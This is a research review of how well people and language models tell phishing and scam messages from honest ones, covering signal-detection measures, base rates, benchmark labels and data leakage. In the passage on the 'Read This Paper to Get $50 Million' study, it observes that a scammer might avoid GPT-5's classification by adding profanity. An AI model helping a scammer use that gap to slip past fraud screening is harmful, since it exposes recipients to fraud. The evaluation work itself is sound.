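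A direct comparison would now be fairly easy to run. The NEST-Phish emails are public and already have 30 human verdicts each, so researchers could give the same 146 emails to a current language model, have it score each one for suspicion and draw its ROC curve. They could then compare its hit rate with people's at the human false-alarm rate of 11%, and check whether it missed the same emails as people. If the model flagged none of the 77 legitimate emails, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would be about 4%, compared with 15% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main risk is that a model would recognise ChatGPT's style, or the emails themselves if they were in its training data. A new set of emails written by people and labelled by the same participants would guard against both.

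## Laboratory studies of how people judge suspicious messages

Comparing people with a language model requires a human baseline, which depends on what the experimenter asks people to do. In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) asked participants whether each email was phishing and what they would do with it. Answers to the second question included clicking the link, replying, archiving the email, deleting it and reporting it as spam.

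The 152 people in the first experiment came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They read a cartoon about spotting phishing, then played an office worker called Kelly Harmon and went through her mail. It held 19 phishing emails adapted from public archives and 19 legitimate ones adapted from real messages. For each email they also rated their confidence and how bad the consequences would be if it was phishing and they fell for it. The researchers varied the order of the two questions and whether they told participants what share of the emails was phishing. In a second experiment they varied which of the two questions people answered.

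### Judging an email and acting on it

Participants in *Gone phishin'* (2016) identified just over half of the phishing emails, according to the university's announcement of the study. Accuracy over all emails averaged 67% across the first experiment and a later replication with 98 people. If "just over half" means 54%, participants must have wrongly flagged about 20% of the legitimate emails, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.9 and a response bias (c) of about 0.4. They were poor at telling phishing from legitimate emails and tended to trust them, although half the emails were phishing and they had just read about the warning signs.

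Participants were more cautious in their actions than in their verdicts, leaving about three-quarters of the phishing links unclicked, including some in emails they had judged legitimate. If leaving a link alone counts as a flag, the hit rate rises from 54% to 75%, but this doesn't mean better judgement. If sensitivity were the same in both tasks, a 75% hit rate would come with a false-alarm rate of about 39%. As in the Heiding experiments, participants probably left some links unclicked because they weren't interested, which would make sensitivity lower for actions than for verdicts.

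Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis found that performance differed between the two tasks, but did not differ with the order of the questions or with whether participants were told what share of the messages were phishing. A classifier that labels messages should therefore be compared with people's verdicts on the messages, since the better figure for unclicked links comes from a different task.

### Confidence and consequences

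Participants who were more sensitive, or more willing to treat emails as legitimate, were also more confident. Those who expected worse consequences from a mistake were less willing to treat emails as legitimate. The formula for the best criterion would predict this, since someone who expects a miss to be harmful should flag emails on weaker evidence. However, the researchers measured these expectations without changing them, so the influence may run the other way, with people who judge more emails to be phishing coming to think of it as more dangerous.

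Confidence was a poor guide to whether a particular judgement was right. Across the experiment and the replication, people were 85% confident on average and 67% accurate. When they were 90–99% confident in their judgement of a phishing email, they were right only 56% of the time. The share of people who recognised a given phishing email ranged from 15% to 85%, but average confidence stayed between 80% and 90% for every email, including those that fooled most people.

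The 30 participants in the NEST-Phish experiment were better at judging their own performance. Winokur and colleagues had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 80 for correct verdicts and 70 for wrong ones, which works out to about 78 overall, close to their accuracy of 82%. But the 10-point gap in confidence is less than half a standard deviation, so a second reviewer who rechecked only the least confident verdicts would still miss many of the errors.

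### How suspicious cues help and mislead

The NEST-Phish participants were also much more sensitive than Canfield's, with a d′ of about 1.9 against 0.9, but had a similar slight bias towards trust, with a c of about 0.3. A neutral criterion would have raised their accuracy only from 82.1% to 82.6%. The emails were probably easier to judge, since the researchers dropped 23 of 169 candidates as ambiguous or contradictory before analysing the verdicts.

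*Signal Detection Theory (SDT) Is Effective for Modeling User Behavior Toward Phishing* (2018) examined the equal-width assumption behind these values for both ordinary and spear phishing and, as the title indicates, supported the theory.

Suspicious features made the NEST-Phish participants better at judging phishing emails and worse at judging legitimate ones, by about the same amount. Such features therefore improve sensitivity only because phishing emails have more of them. Of the six features the researchers counted, phishing emails had 3.2 on average and legitimate emails had 1.6.

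By a rough calculation, this difference explains only about a fifth of the participants' ability to separate the two kinds of message. The rest must come from clues that were not counted, such as a lookalike web address, an attachment whose name ends in ".pdf.exe", or an IT department asking about payroll.

Some of the six features are also far more informative than others, as their frequencies in the collection show.

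| Feature | Phishing emails | Legitimate emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent language | 62% | 10% | 6.0 |
| Request for personal information | 32% | 6% | 4.9 |
| External sender | 74% | 18% | 4.1 |
| Generic greeting | 61% | 45% | 1.3 |
| Link | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| Attachment | 28% | 25% | 1.1 |

The ratio is the factor by which a feature, taken alone, multiplies the odds that an email is phishing. A generic greeting barely changes those odds, yet it came first among the nine warning signs in the participants' training. Someone who follows that advice will flag more legitimate email and catch only a little more phishing.

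When fraud is rare, even a useful warning sign can appear mostly in legitimate messages. Hakim and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that one email in 392 is phishing. At that rate, more than 98 in 100 urgent emails would be legitimate, even if urgency were as informative in real mail as it is in this collection. It may not be, because the researchers decided how often each feature appeared in the collection.

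People also seemed to demand more evidence for some subjects than for others. The published rates give a criterion (c) of −0.2 for emails about surveys and prizes, which participants flagged readily, and 0.7 for emails about physical access and security, which they flagged less readily. Each value rests on seven emails or fewer, and a lower c could also mean that both honest and fraudulent emails on that subject look more suspicious. In either case, an attacker would benefit from choosing a subject that people flag less often.

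### When fraud is rare

Both experiments used roughly equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails to handle in a simulated clerical job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of them were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell increasingly steeply as attacks became rarer.

A stricter criterion alone could produce such a drop. If the NEST-Phish participants kept their d′ of 1.9 but flagged only 1% of legitimate mail, their hit rate would fall from 75% to 33%. At the lowest attack rate in Sawyer and Hancock's study, each person saw only three attacks. That is far too few to estimate an individual's d′, so the study can't rule out a loss of sensitivity.

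Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, concluded that a heavy email load and a low share of phishing can both influence how people classify emails. Sarno (2020), in *Does One Bad Phish Spoil the Whole Email Load?*, concluded that both can reduce fraud detection, and found that tips embedded in the emails improved performance. Neither work settles whether load and a low share of phishing reduce people's ability to tell phishing from legitimate email (sensitivity) or change how readily they call an email phishing (criterion). Phishing detection was near chance in all of Sarno and Neider's experiments, which left little sensitivity to lose, so a change of criterion more likely explains much of the effect, though sensitivity may also have fallen further.

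The clearest separation of the two effects comes from a study that did not use email. In the first fake-ID experiment of *You shall not pass*, 91 students compared 140 pairs of photographs, of which 20%, 50% or 80% showed two different people. The rarity of mismatches shifted the students' criterion but had no detectable effect on their d′. Their graded answers, however, showed a small difference in sensitivity, with a partial area under the ROC curve of 0.44 at 20% mismatches and 0.47 at 50%. Sensitivity was also slightly lower at 80% mismatches than at 50%, so rarity alone cannot explain the pattern.

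The pairs in that experiment were fairly easy because the two photographs of a genuine match were taken on the same day. In two further experiments, they were taken at least six months or a year apart, and some students received feedback on their answers. The harder photographs and the feedback both made the effect of rarity worse, by reducing sensitivity as well as shifting the criterion. A careful imitation of a colleague's email is arguably closer to these harder cases. For messages, the best-supported conclusion is that rarity makes people stricter. It may also make them less able to detect fraud that is hard to recognise.

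Feedback in daily life could strengthen the shift by teaching people that trust is rewarded. People who trust a genuine email usually get confirmation when the sender replies or the parcel arrives, but those who fall for phishing may never find out which message was to blame.

Training can show people the phishing emails they rarely see in their inboxes. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people on emails of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing, and tested them before and after on sets with only 20% phishing. *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that more frequent phishing in training increases sensitivity to phishing emails and also affects response bias. If much of the gain comes from being readier to call any email phishing, it may fade once people return to an inbox where phishing is rare.

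Sawyer and Hancock call the wider problem a "prevalence paradox": the more attacks automatic defences remove, the more likely people are to miss those that remain. Better filters can still reduce the amount of phishing that gets through. Suppose a filter improves from stopping 90% of phishing to 99%, and recipients' hit rate falls from 75% to 33% as a result. The share of all phishing that gets past both still falls from 2.5% to 0.7%. The gain would have been larger if recipients had stayed as watchful, so a forecast that assumes a fixed hit rate will overstate it.

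### Differences between people

Averages hide large differences in how readily people label an email as phishing. Canfield noted that some participants identified the vast majority of the phishing emails only because they thought everything was phishing.

The combined data from the first experiment and the replication suggest that such differences were widespread. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items ranks people, was 0.77 for phishing emails, 0.77 for legitimate emails and only 0.59 for all of them together. These values imply a correlation of −0.36 or stronger between people's accuracy on phishing emails and their accuracy on legitimate ones. The negative correlation suggests that people differed more in criterion than in sensitivity, because if sensitivity were the main difference, those who did well on one kind of email would also do well on the other.

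Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, reached a compatible result with 150 psychology students. The students rated the maliciousness of 40 emails from 0 to 100 and chose to keep each one, bin it or seek more information. Missing phishing and binning genuine mail were distinct and stable tendencies. Intelligence helped to predict accuracy on both kinds of email, as expected if it raises d′. Perceived maliciousness also mattered for both, but a general inclination to see malice should reduce misses and increase false alarms, which amounts to a lower criterion.

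Such variation can lower the d′ calculated from pooled rates. If two people each have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of −1 and the other a c of 1, their average hit rate is 74% and their average false-alarm rate is 26%, which gives a d′ of only 1.3. The pooled figures for Canfield's and Winokur's participants may therefore understate the sensitivity of a typical individual. A language model run with one fixed instruction and threshold has no such spread of criteria, which gives it a slight advantage in comparisons with pooled human results.

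Sensitivity, the ability to tell phishing emails from safe ones, appears to decline with age. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues, 2024), 182 adults aged 18 to 90 rated 20 phishing and 20 safe emails on a four-point scale. The sensitivity score fell by 0.008 per year of age, or 0.4 over fifty years. The decline was steeper for people with weaker working memory, but only among the 46 with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

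Pehlivanoglu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier laboratory studies disagree about the effect of age. In one experiment, older people detected more phishing than younger people when classifying emails. Older people could catch more phishing yet be worse at telling it from legitimate email if they are more willing to flag messages in general, so the studies may disagree less than they seem to.

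### More caution or more ability

An employer can try to change users' sensitivity or their response bias. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, simulated a population of users, using sensitivity and bias values from previous research, and estimated how much money different interventions would save. The most vulnerable users were both less cautious and less able to tell phishing from legitimate mail, and they accounted for a large share of the total risk. Targeting them produced by far the largest net benefit. Changing users' response bias produced a larger net benefit than raising their sensitivity.

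An invented example shows the reason. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 emails are phishing, and that people begin with a hit rate of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, roughly those of Canfield's participants. One form of training lowers c by half a unit, and another raises d′ by half a unit.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Phishing caught, of 10 | Honest mail flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
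| Before training | 54% | 20% | 5.4 | 198 |
| More caution | 73% | 37% | 7.3 | 363 |
| More ability | 64% | 14% | 6.4 | 136 |

Making people more cautious catches about one more phishing email per 1,000 messages than improving their ability does, but it also raises 227 more false alarms. Caution is the better choice only if a miss costs at least 250 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm again takes one minute of an employee's time, worth about 58 cents, a miss would have to cost at least about $147. A successful attack can easily cost more than that, but many misses cause no loss, and discarding a genuine invoice costs more than 58 cents.

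The example also treats the two changes as equally easy to produce, which they probably aren't. Canfield suspected that the common practice of sending staff fake phishing emails, and instructing those who fall for them, mostly makes people more cautious rather than more discerning. An employer who counts only the fake emails that staff catch will judge the training a success either way. Adding some genuine but unusual messages to the test would show whether the training had also raised false alarms.

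### Trained reviewers and security analysts

Participants in the Canfield, NEST-Phish, Kleitman and Pehlivanoglu studies were online workers, local residents and students. A cartoon or a short module on warning signs doesn't make them trained reviewers, so their error rates describe lay recipients. Few measured hit and false-alarm rates exist for security analysts judging suspicious messages, and the lay figures are not a sound substitute.

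Analysts can gather more evidence about a message than its recipient can. They can trace the servers it passed through, open its link on an isolated machine or phone the supposed sender, and each of these should raise d′. How much of this advantage survives under time pressure would have to be measured. Experience may also change the criterion. In research on lie detection, police officers and other professionals have generally been no better than lay people at spotting lies, but more inclined to suspect them and more overconfident. The comparison is loose, because a lie told face to face leaves no technical traces.

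The mix of messages also differs. If one email in 392 is phishing, and recipients flag 33% of phishing emails and 1% of legitimate ones and pass on everything they flag, then about 8% of the emails that reach the analyst are phishing, thirty times the share in the inbox. All of these emails have already looked suspicious to someone, so the legitimate ones are harder to clear than those in a random sample of mail.

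Ordinary records of analysts' decisions would not show how accurate they are, because the analyst's verdict is often recorded as the correct answer. If an analyst clears a phishing email, the mistake may never be discovered. To measure both missed fraud and false alarms, an organisation would have to add messages it already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate to the queue, without telling the analysts which they were.

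### From the laboratory to the inbox

Making half of the messages fraudulent keeps experiments to a practical length. The NEST-Phish results are based on 69 phishing emails. If only one email in 392 had been phishing, a participant would have had to judge about 27,000 emails to see that many, which would have taken about 170 hours at the experiment's actual pace of roughly 23 seconds per email.

A test with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate emails works well for finding out which emails deceive people, which cues they use and whether training improves their sensitivity. It is a poorer guide to how many fraudulent messages they will catch at work, because the rarity of such messages can shift people's criterion for flagging them. It is also a poorer guide to what share of their flags will be correct. If the NEST-Phish participants kept the same hit and false-alarm rates in an inbox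 with one phishing email in 392, only about one in sixty of their flags would be correct.

Sensitivity may also differ outside the laboratory. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* cautions that participants in its laboratory task knew the purpose of the research in advance, which makes people more suspicious and analytical, and that they had unlimited time. Both conditions are likely to raise performance above what the same people would achieve during a normal workday.

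Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, compared test scores with real computer use. Their 98 participants belonged to the Security Behavior Observatory, a long-running project whose members let researchers monitor their home computers. Their sensitivity was similar to that of the online workers. Test performance correlated with answers to a questionnaire about security habits, but was unrelated to whether the computers had malicious software or files or had connected to malicious web addresses.

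This is weak evidence against the test. About 90% of the computers with usable records had malicious files, which left few clean ones for comparison, and such files can come from downloads unrelated to email. The sample was also small for detecting a modest relationship.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues used a test closer to the laboratory task. Over 30 days they sent each participant 60 simulated phishing emails, without the participant's knowledge, and recorded who opened them, clicked a link or submitted information. People who had been better at telling phishing from genuine emails in the laboratory were less susceptible at home, with a correlation of −0.21. A study of 98 people would fail to detect a correlation that size nearly half the time, so the two results do not conflict.

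Even so, laboratory sensitivity accounts for only about 4% of the variation in susceptibility (a correlation of −0.21), and part of that may reflect age, which was related to both. The home measure also included no legitimate emails, so someone who rarely opened any email would have seemed good at avoiding phishing.

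## Benchmark tests of language models and what their labels can settle

Most of the evidence on language-model classifiers comes from benchmarks, which involve no human participants. A benchmark is a collection of messages, each labeled in advance, for example as "phishing" or "legitimate". A program sends the messages to the model one at a time with a fixed instruction, extracts a verdict from each reply and counts how often the verdict matches the label. The score therefore measures agreement with the labels, which equals accuracy only if the labels are right.

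The way a test extracts verdicts from a model's replies can change the result. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) reports that a small model, Qwen 7B, scored 0% in some tests because it did not answer in the required format. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) excludes replies from which no verdict could be extracted. Counting such replies as errors makes a formatting fault look like poor detection, while leaving them out hides a fault that would matter in a working filter.

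Many papers report an F1 score as well as accuracy, or instead of it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Correctly passing an honest message does not raise it, and it depends on the base rate because precision does.

### Why the scores differ so much

Hasan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, which date from 2024 and 2025, on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 safe emails. Accuracy was 95%, 94% and 88%, respectively. For a second set, with 20 phishing emails and 180 safe ones, they reported F1 instead. It averaged 0.66 with the first set's prompt, which lists warning signs, and 0.79 with a prompt that only asked for the email to be classified.

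The models may have done no worse on the second set. A screener that catches 95% of phishing and flags 5% of legitimate mail has an F1 of 0.95 when half the mail is phishing and 0.79 when a tenth of it is. If each model made both kinds of error equally often on the balanced set and kept the same error rates on the second, the average F1 would drop from 0.92 to about 0.72, which would account for most of the drop to 0.66.

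The figures for the smaller set are also rough. With 20 phishing emails, hit rates should be multiples of five percentage points, yet the paper reports rates of 87.5% and 97.5%. Grok-3's precision of 0.343 and hit rate of 0.975 should give an F1 of 0.51, but the paper reports 0.46.

Scores were much lower in a test of scam messages, but for a different reason. For *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026), Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues collected 2,742 real items, mostly screenshots converted to text, from a Reddit forum about scams, an image search and paid contributors. They labelled 1,295 as scams, 645 as clean and 802 as uncertain. They tested nine models from 2023 and 2024: two from Mistral, four of Meta's Llama models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and one listed as "ChatGPT 4o1", presumably OpenAI's o1. Llama 3.1 70B had the best score,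 65%, after seeing ten labelled examples. Without examples, o1 did best with 64%.

The third label, "uncertain", accounts for much of the gap. A screener that judged every scam and clean item correctly but never answered "uncertain" would score only 71%. Calculated from the published rates, o1's accuracy was 81% on items with a definite label and 23% on those labelled uncertain, which produced about five-eighths of its errors. But some smaller models really were poor at the task. With the simplest prompt, Llama 3 8B called about 96% of all items scams, and the proportion of actual scams among them was barely higher than in the whole collection.

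A newer model shows the same effect of a third label. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Qwen 2.5 72B to sort 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and valid mail. Gemini was right on 73%, but about four-fifths of its errors were spam emails it labeled valid. It labeled only 33 phishing emails valid. Whether an unwanted conference invitation counts as spam depends on the recipient's taste, so this score is a weak measure of fraud detection.

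At the high end, *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Ganiuly and Smaiyl, 2025) reported an average F1 of 0.96 for GPT-4 on five email collections. The table lists the best result of each test and the labels the model could choose from.

| Test | Labels | Best language model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilertsen and colleagues, 100 emails | phishing or not | GPT-4o-mini | 97% accuracy |
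| Ganiuly and Smaiyl, five collections | phishing, safe | GPT-4 | 97% accuracy, F1 0.96 |
| Hasan and colleagues, half phishing | phishing, safe | GPT-4o | 95% accuracy |
| Hasan and colleagues, a tenth phishing | phishing, safe | Claude Sonnet 4 | F1 0.87 |
| Toth and colleagues | phishing, spam, valid | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% accuracy |
| Topcuoglu and colleagues | scam, clean, uncertain | Llama 3.1 70B | 65% accuracy |

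How much of each message the models are given also matters. The three language models in *JEV vs. LLMs*, one of them Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, raised many false alarms, but they were not given the body of any email. Each record held only the sender's address, the subject line, the length, an urgency score, a count of spelling errors, and whether there was a link or an attachment. The best of the four systems, a specialised decision model called Jev, was 79.67% accurate. A person given only these details might not have done much better.

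None of these tests includes the strongest models available in December 2026, so the measured error rates may already be out of date. The base rate, the choice of labels and missing information would still affect a better model's results.

### Missed scams and flagged honest messages

Only one of the four models tested in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* fits the paper's general conclusion that models flag too many harmless messages. That model, Mistral Fraud, was trained on invented fraud transcripts and flagged 60.2% of the benign conversations. Llama 3.3 flagged 0.5% of them and missed 6.9% of the scams. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout also raised relatively few false alarms but missed more scams than Llama 3.3, with GPT-5 missing 18.8%. GPT-5's interface would not process 3.5% of the scam messages because of content such as profanity, so a scammer might avoid classification by including profanity.

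The models correctly classified most scams that follow a template, such as fake delivery notices and road-toll demands, which use nearly the same wording each time and contain a link. They had more trouble with romance scams and above all with "wrong number" scams, which begin with a friendly message apparently meant for someone else and turn to money only after the recipient has replied. The opening message may contain no sign of fraud. Reports of scams that depend on a reply roughly doubled each year between 2020 and 2025, while reports of those that depend on a click grew by 57% a year. A benchmark made up mainly of delivery and toll scams will therefore overstate how well a model protects people.

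When the evidence appears only as a conversation develops, the screener has to follow the conversation. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a system that keeps a running summary of the exchange. It caught 126 of 128 scam conversations, 94 through its conversation-level detector and 32 through a detector for single messages. It also flagged four of 150 honest conversations. In all four, someone had contacted a wrong number and kept chatting, which was the same pattern that exposed the scams. The real detection rate may be lower because language models helped produce part of the benchmark.

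Smaller models without such a system can fail completely. *Beyond Detection* (2026) had five models follow 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones turn by turn, with the option to intervene at any point. Qwen2.5-7B never intervened. Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 24% of the scams and 32% of the legitimate conversations, which gives a slightly negative d′. Another model intervened in half of the scams, always before the scammer made the unsafe request, and raised one false alarm.

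Two commercial models can also differ widely in how often they mistake the same honest messages for scams. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) reports that Gemini labelled 351 of 1,426 non-scam messages as scams, or about 25%, compared with about 3% for GPT-4o. The gap between their overall accuracies, 87% and 97%, understates the difference in false alarms that an operator would see.

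False-alarm rates can also differ by language. Hasan and colleagues had 170 legitimate emails translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 2.4% of the English originals and, on average, 24.1% of the translations. The content was the same, so the extra false alarms came from either the change of language or awkward translation. A false-alarm rate measured on fluent English may therefore not hold for people who write in another language.

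### Intent and wording

A message is fraudulent because of its sender's intent, which the text does not always reveal. An email asking staff to sign in and confirm their bank details before payday is routine if the payroll department sent it and phishing if an attacker copied it. A screener that sees only the text must give both the same verdict. If a fifth of phishing messages were exact copies of genuine ones, no text-only screener could catch more than 80% of phishing without also flagging some of the genuine originals.

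Topcuoglu and colleagues introduced their "uncertain" label for this kind of case, where even expert annotators could not decide without outside information, such as the sender's address or where a link leads. Uncertain items make up 29% of the collection, and 33% of a second collection of 59,991 items on which a security company repeated part of the experiment. The models underused the label. The published rates imply that o1 called at least 350 of the 802 uncertain items scams.

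The test's apparent results depend on how one counts these items. If all of them were honest, o1's false-alarm rate would be 43%. If all were fraudulent, its hit rate would fall from 92% to between 74% and 87%. A benchmark that drops ambiguous messages avoids this problem, but it also removes many of the hardest ones. That raises the measured d′ of both people and models, and it can hide a difference between the two on the messages where a second opinion would be most useful.

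The paid contributors' messages show how unclear the text can be. Topcuoglu and colleagues asked them for screenshots of legitimate messages, but labelled only 376 of the 857 submissions clean, 279 scams and 202 uncertain. Some contributors may have ignored the instruction or failed to recognise a scam. Others may have known that a message was genuine because they had ordered the parcel it mentioned, but the annotators could not know about the order.

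However, language models can often identify what the sender of a message wants the reader to do. Eilertsen and colleagues had models sort phishing emails by whether the reader was meant to follow a link, open an attachment or continue through another channel, such as a phone call. The three better models chose the right category for 77% to 95% of the emails. The percentages imply that there were 43 phishing emails, so each email accounts for more than two percentage points.

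The researchers call these categories "intent", but the categories describe the method of attack. Honest senders also want people to open attachments and follow links. When Toth and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the action requested in each of 99 emails, a third of them legitimate, it matched the experts' answer in all five runs for 98% of the emails. This shows that models can identify requests in both honest and fraudulent mail, which helps a reviewer decide what to check. To recognise fraud, a model must also judge whether the sender would plausibly make that request in that way.

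### Is there a general signal of lying?

A model could avoid that problem if liars wrote differently from honest people. Psychologists have proposed many such differences, including less detail, fewer first-person pronouns and more negative emotion. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tested these differences by separating honesty from factual truth. Participants wrote arguments in favour of a given statement and reported whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, even if the statement was true.

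None of the proposed cues correlated more than negligibly with deception in these texts, in German or in English. Instructed language models and classifiers trained on the texts both performed near chance. Some did well on older collections of lies, but the cues that worked differed between collections. Velutharambath and colleagues concluded that earlier successes probably came from peculiarities in how researchers had gathered those older texts.

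The language models mostly called the arguments truthful, and larger models had the same bias. Their explanations suggest that they treated factual correctness and expressions of personal opinion as signs of honesty. Asking them to reason step by step did not make them reliable and instead biased them towards calling texts deceptive.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) obtained a similar result with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Four models judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, court testimony, interviews about cheating and opinions about friends. Each model used the principles of seven theories of deception, one at a time, with and without passages from the theorists' publications. Across 39,200 judgements, accuracy was 54.6%, about what people typically achieve, and the models called 58.3% of the statements truthful.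 With equal numbers of truths and lies, these figures correspond to a d′ of only about 0.2.

Accuracy ranged from 51% to 59% depending on the theory used, while the share of statements judged truthful ranged from 32% to 88%. In signal-detection terms, the theories mostly shifted the criterion, which is the threshold for judging a statement truthful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model and also judged the largest share of statements truthful.

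These results count against the idea that a model can detect fraud from a general style of deceit. They do not mean that phishing is undetectable, because a hotel review or an opinion about a friend contains no lookalike web address or request for a password, and its writer had little to gain by lying. The results also show that truth bias depends on the task, since many models that screen messages for fraud have the opposite bias and flag too readily. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model's bias in one setting will carry over to another.

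### Errors in the labels

If a label is wrong, a correct verdict counts as a mistake. Toth and colleagues generated six variants of each original email and gave them the original's label. They then looked for emails that a model misjudged in every version. One came from the Nazario corpus, a widely used public archive of phishing, but was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Its six variants had the same wrong label, so the benchmark contained seven mislabeled emails. The team corrected this in the published version of the benchmark.

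Random label errors lower the measured d′. Suppose a screener catches 95% of fraud and flags 5% of honest mail, which gives a d′ of 3.3. If 5% of the labels of each kind are wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the screener's errors, its measured rates become 90.5% and 9.5%, and its d′ drops to 2.6. Even a perfect screener would score only 3.3 on the same test. Label errors hide differences between very good screeners, including any advantage a model has over people.

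Another difficulty is that many benchmarks treat human judgement as the truth. Two annotators labelled one of the collections used by Ganiuly and Smaiyl, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.91. On a balanced collection, this means they disagreed about roughly 4.5% of the emails before settling their differences. GPT-4's F1 on this collection was 0.97, so its errors were about as common as the annotators' disagreements. The model may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors.

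Annotators' mistakes are also unlikely to be random. If annotators wrongly labelled 50 skilful frauds in a set of 1,000 messages as legitimate, people fooled by only those 50 would score 100%, while a model that judged every message correctly would score 95%. Labels based on human opinion therefore favour people, just as those based on a model's opinion would favour similar models. Only outside evidence, such as the sender's confirmation or a record of the attack, avoids both biases.

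The Reddit study of mobile scams used even weaker labels, counting messages as scams because users had posted them in forums about scams. Topcuoglu and colleagues examined 1,270 posts from one of those forums and judged 716 to be scams, 118 (9%) clean and 436 uncertain. They chose posts that asked whether something was a scam, so these were probably more doubtful than most. Still, if 9% of the larger collection were honest messages and GPT-5 had correctly passed them all, its true miss rate would be about 10% instead of 18.8%.

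### Honest and fraudulent mail from different places

A benchmark can have correct labels and still measure something other than fraud detection. Winokur and colleagues note that several public collections contain only phishing or only legitimate mail, so researchers often combine two. A common pair is the Nazario corpus and the internal mail of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, found that the most used collections consisted largely of mail from the early 2000s.

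In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) combined 2,500 phishing emails from the Nazario collection, dated 2015 to 2024, with 2,500 legitimate emails from Enron. BERT, a small language model from 2018, reached 98.6% accuracy after training on part of this set. But the two groups of emails also differ in decade, company, topic and formatting, so a classifier could score very well by recognising Enron's emails without learning anything about deceit.

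Tests on unfamiliar messages show how much a high score depends on such differences. Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026), in *AURA*, cite a combination of ten classifiers that was 99% accurate on familiar collections but caught only 90% of the spam in a new one. Topcuoglu and colleagues saw a larger drop when they trained BERT on their scam messages. It scored 59% on held-out messages from the same collection and 39% on the security company's messages. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such training, scored 61% and 60%.

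This is an advantage for language models that work from instructions alone, since they have not learned the patterns of one collection. However, always answering "scam" would have scored 52% on the company's messages, so 60% is still a weak result.

Honest messages that are unlike scams also inflate d′. In the Reddit study, the honest messages were general chat. Llama 3.3 flagged 0.5% of them, and its d′ was about 4.1. If the honest messages had been genuine bank warnings and delivery notices, and it had flagged 10% of them, its d′ would have been 2.8. The scam texts were also extracted from screenshots with text-recognition software, which leaves errors and traces of the phone's display, so format alone could help to separate them from the honest messages. People tested on harder honest messages would look worse than the model even if they were equally good at detecting scams.

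Synthetic messages can also reveal their labels through the rules used to generate them. Toth and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash supply missing web addresses and file names, and then generate new versions of the emails. Their rules allowed only invented or lookalike domains in phishing emails impersonating well-known organisations, but permitted real company domains in spam and legitimate mail. When the tested models were given senders, links and attachments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's false phishing alarms on valid mail fell from 398 to 215 and Qwen's missed phishing emails fell from 1,190 to 882. These details should help in practice too, but part of the improvement may come from the rule linking domains to labels.

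Outside evidence helps models less when it is messier. When Topcuoglu and colleagues gave models automated safety ratings for the links in a set of real messages, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose by one percentage point, but the share of scams that GPT-4 Turbo caught fell from 83% to 11%.

### Messages the model may have seen before

Public collections may be part of a model's training data. Eilertsen and colleagues noticed that models sometimes recognised Enron emails, and they removed those that obviously referred to the company. Recognition would raise the measured d′, because the model could recall that Enron's mail is honest instead of judging the message. It would also make a comparison with people unfair, since few participants would know the archive.

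Toth and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing 3,000 emails from public collections with 300 from private inboxes. Qwen did much worse on the private emails and on reworded versions. They interpret this as a strong sign of overlap with its training data, though the private emails may simply have been harder for Qwen. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well on public and private emails when given only the subject and text, which is some evidence that its high score for phishing did not depend on having seen the emails in training.

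A fair test of whether a model identifies fraudulent messages better than people do would use new messages, draw the honest and fraudulent ones from the same setting, and check the labels against evidence that neither the model nor the people are given. Few of the benchmarks meet even two of these conditions.

### Stated confidence and explanations

A monitor could send doubtful cases to a person if the model's stated confidence were reliable. Confidence is calibrated when, for example, 80% of the messages that a model rates as 80% likely to be phishing are phishing. The expected calibration error is the average difference between the stated probability and the observed rate of phishing, calculated within bands of similar stated probability and weighted by the number of messages in each band.

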